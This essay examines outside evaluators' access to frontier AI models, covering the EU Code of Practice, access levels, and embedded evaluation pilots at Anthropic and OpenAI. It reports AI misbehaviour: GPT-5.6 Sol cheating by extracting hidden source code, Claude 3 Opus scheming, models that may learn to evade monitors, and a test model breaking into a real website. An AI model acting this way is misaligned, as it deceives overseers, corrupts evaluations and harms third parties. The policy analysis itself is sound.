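Honest researchers need some protection from the developer, which can refuse access, shorten a project, hold back findings or suspend an account. An EU code sets out what some evaluators should receive, and contracts with developers cover the rest.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Under an appendix to the Code, developers that sign must give model evaluation teams adequate access, including, as appropriate, access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They must also consider the security risks of such access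 and protect the evaluations accordingly.

This wording gives developers considerable discretion. They judge what is appropriate, a company that never trained a helpful-only model has none to provide, and an evaluation team may consist of the company's own staff. The Code is stricter after release, when, as Charnock and colleagues read it, signatories must give external evaluators the model version with the fewest mitigations, along with its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They infer that companies probably must give evaluators the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar.

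The Code covers evaluators who assess systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A researcher repeating OpenAI's emergent misalignment experiments for scientific reasons could not rely on it for access. Most of the ten thousand researchers in Kokotajlo's proposal couldn't either, because companies choose their own evaluators and need only an adequate number of them. Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, don't have to follow it, though the Act still binds them.

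The Code also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have often given less. Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, and METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access to Mythos 5.1. A longer period lets evaluators design new tests and rerun failed ones, but it can delay a release, and the model may change so much during that time that the version tested differs from the final product. More time with a helpful-only model also creates more opportunity for misuse.

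### Three levels of access

The Code does not spell out what "appropriate" access is. It may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 to match these standards:

| Level | Access to the model | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers only, but including helpful-only versions, training checkpoints, chains of thought, and the option to turn classifiers off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
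| AL2 | AL1, plus unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, word probabilities and classifier responses | At least 20 business days | Models with significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | AL2, plus the model's internal activity, custom training methods and direct access to the classifiers | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

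Evaluators also learn more about the model at each higher level. At AL1 a company might only confirm or deny statements about its internal tests, while at AL3 it would share the full reports and transcripts.

Helpful-only access falls in AL1, the lowest level, because the levels measure how far an evaluator can see into a model and alter it. Someone who only reads answers learns little about the model's design, so the developer's trade secrets are fairly safe. The risk of misuse follows a different order. A person who wants instructions for a weapon gains a lot from a helpful-only model's answers and almost nothing from the word probabilities of a model that refuses. The light security that would suit the rest of AL1 may therefore be too light for a helpful-only model.

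At AL2, an evaluator could also make a helpful-only model by fine-tuning away the refusals. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today, using APIs, secure computing environments and non-disclosure agreements to contain the remaining risks. Their argument is more convincing for trade secrets than for misuse, because a non-disclosure agreement gives an established evaluator strong reasons to keep a secret but won't deter someone who is planning an attack.

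### The first employee-level access

The best-known early case of deep access is that of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. In 2024 he became a contractor at Anthropic so that he could use its models as an employee would. In his experiment, Claude 3 Opus came to scheme, or hide its aims from its developers, without much prompting. He had done almost all of the work outside the company, and wanted the access to redo some experiments in simpler ways and add others. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared seven AI companies in July 2025, his was the only case of employee-level access it listed.

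With Anthropic's agreement, Greenblatt published the confidentiality section of his contract. It covered anything Anthropic told him and any non-public information he created during the work, and he needed written permission to disclose any of it. The contract made an exception for reporting suspected crimes in confidence to officials or a lawyer. Under these terms, Anthropic could have kept much of the research secret, but it let him publish.

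Greenblatt had no equity in Anthropic and no agreement that stopped him from criticising it, and he asked for as little pay as possible. He argued that outside researchers with this kind of access have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. Another participant in an online discussion of the arrangement thought most of the conflict remained, because people who hope for another contract, or for access in the first place, may hold back criticism. Greenblatt accepted that researchers can become dependent on access but still thought not being an employee made a substantial difference.

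### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators more often work remotely. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final and "railfree" versions of the model, its raw chain of thought, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. The model made this difficult by cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR scored these attempts in three ways:

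| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

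OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood informally that the staff would check it only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But METR disclosed that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Since METR's own tests were inconclusive, that right could have covered some of its most useful evidence. The conclusion suited OpenAI, so nobody learned how the company would have treated an unwelcome one. METR called the evaluation an excellent step forward but warned the public not to treat it as robust oversight.

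METR found the model's open misbehavior mildly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and the company had reported it. But METR also pointed out that this kind of test can't establish whether a later model that appears better behaved has only learned to avoid detection. To find that out, an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Evaluators inside the companies

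Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The following month, six METR employees started working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help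 malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, unlike in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation without being able to check it.

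Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges' strongest point is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

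OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. So far this has led to a November pilot with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities for that work. Goodfire will analyse the internal activity of models, which Charnock and colleagues classed in January as beyond the state of the art for outsiders. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looks a lot like contract work.

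Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models subvert their developers' controls. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

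Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models and many earlier transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI had to approve the staff who took part. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and the contract forbids Transluce from publishing results about such models. Transluce may give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn least about internal-only models, which were the ones that worried Kokotajlo.

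| Arrangement | Access | Length | Supervision | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt at Anthropic, 2024 | Employee-level use of models | One project | Contractor, working with an Anthropic alignment team | Anthropic's permission for non-public information |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and railfree versions, chain of thought | Not stated | Remote, through an API | OpenAI's approval of the post |
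| METR on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | One model with visible reasoning | 10 business days | Remote, through an API | Anthropic could edit, and METR signed off |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like | Ongoing | On site, with company equipment | METR publishes, Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints and records, now in dispute | Four months | On site, with pre-approved contacts | Apollo publishes, OpenAI can ask for redactions |
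| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks | On site, with staff subject to OpenAI's approval | Transluce publishes, except on internal-only models |

The embedded projects are mostly about alignment and monitoring, not dangerous knowledge. OpenAI does not mention helpful-only models in its description of Apollo's access, though some early checkpoints may not have had refusal training. SecureBio's work with the helpful-only GPT-6 Astra is still the clearest example of an outsider using such a model to test for biological risks.

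### The dispute over OpenAI's programme

Critics quickly compared the November terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the projects were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, which is hard to do through a list of contacts the company has chosen.

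OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge.

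In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI took the assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision in public while discussions continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo and considered the access too limited to test the claims Apollo was meant to assess.

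Public statements don't settle who is right. OpenAI had promised only "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, and Chen's word "initial" allows for more later. But a narrow scope suits some of Apollo's questions much better than others. With access to one part of one model's training, Apollo might find out whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's employees were using them. METR's first assessment at OpenAI is also narrow, covering a single training run, but METR's question is about that run.

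The dispute shows the value of Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work. Under a stricter non-disclosure agreement, the public might have learned of the problem only from a report with little detail, or not at all.

### Why developers keep these powers

Evaluators accept some of the restrictions. METR thinks it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details, because developers can then share more with evaluators. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Otherwise, attackers could use a published flaw before the company had fixed it.

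Outside evaluators can also cause harm by accident. OpenAI describes a third-party test in which its models were supposed to attack a simulated network without internet access. A configuration error left the test connected to the internet, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into that site and also found and used login details for it. Nobody involved had bad intentions, and stricter vetting of the evaluators would not have prevented the break-in.

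Each of these reasons supports a particular power. Confidentiality justifies removing technical details from a report, but not vetoing its conclusions. The need to fix a flaw justifies delaying publication until a set date. Accidents like the one with the website justify inspecting an evaluator's test setup and monitoring its runs, but not controlling what it publishes. A contract that listed each power separately, with its reason and limit, would protect the developer almost as well as a general right of approval.

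Developers also have limited staff to supervise outsiders. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person for each evaluation, accounts that expire automatically, and common standards so that the parties don't negotiate every contract from scratch. One such standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report its working conditions at OpenAI.

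### Suspension and the safe harbour proposal

A developer that monitors researchers for misuse needs the power to suspend them, but it could also use that power against critics. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts during good-faith work without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Many researchers wait to see what happens to others before they start. Some choose harmless topics over important ones, or share their findings only with close contacts.

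An unfair suspension would be harder to recognise with a helpful-only model. Honest researchers' work also sets off the monitor, so the developer could always point to some alarming transcripts. It might have to keep its reasons secret to avoid revealing how the monitor works. Outsiders would then be unable to tell whether the developer had stopped a weapon maker or silenced a critic. A developer can also avoid an open conflict by narrowing a project or not renewing it.

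Even well-known evaluators may not be free to say publicly that a company denied them access. Asked about this in a forum discussion in July 2026, a METR staff member guessed that METR could say so at some point, usually in its report on the model, depending on its agreement with the company. Transluce's project has better terms on this. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and it can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. That committee is independent of the executives but is part of the foundation's board. A researcher suspended over alleged misuse would be better off with a right to appeal to someone outside the company.

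Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. A legal safe harbour would shield good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep people who misuse models from claiming the same protection, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts qualify, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The US Justice Department set a precedent in 2022 when it announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith computer security research.

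The proposal was for publicly released models. Full immunity from suspension would be reckless with a helpful-only model, because auditors could find misuse but not stop it. The appeals version would work better, because the developer could suspend an account immediately. An independent body would have to review the decision within a few days, and the researcher would keep the right to publish results from before the suspension. If an independent custodian held the transcripts, it would already have the evidence for the review.

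Companies have adopted little of this for researchers in general. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety researchers free credits, typically up to $1,000, but applied their standard usage policies, so the researchers could test only what those policies allowed. Longpre and colleagues had also complained that access often depended on personal connections, and OpenAI's choice of four established organisations does not change that.

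The EU Code comes closest to a safe harbour. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure policy. But this promise is part of the Code's provisions on monitoring after release and covers evaluators the company has already accepted. It would not clearly protect a team like Apollo's, which works on unreleased models, or an independent researcher with an ordinary account.
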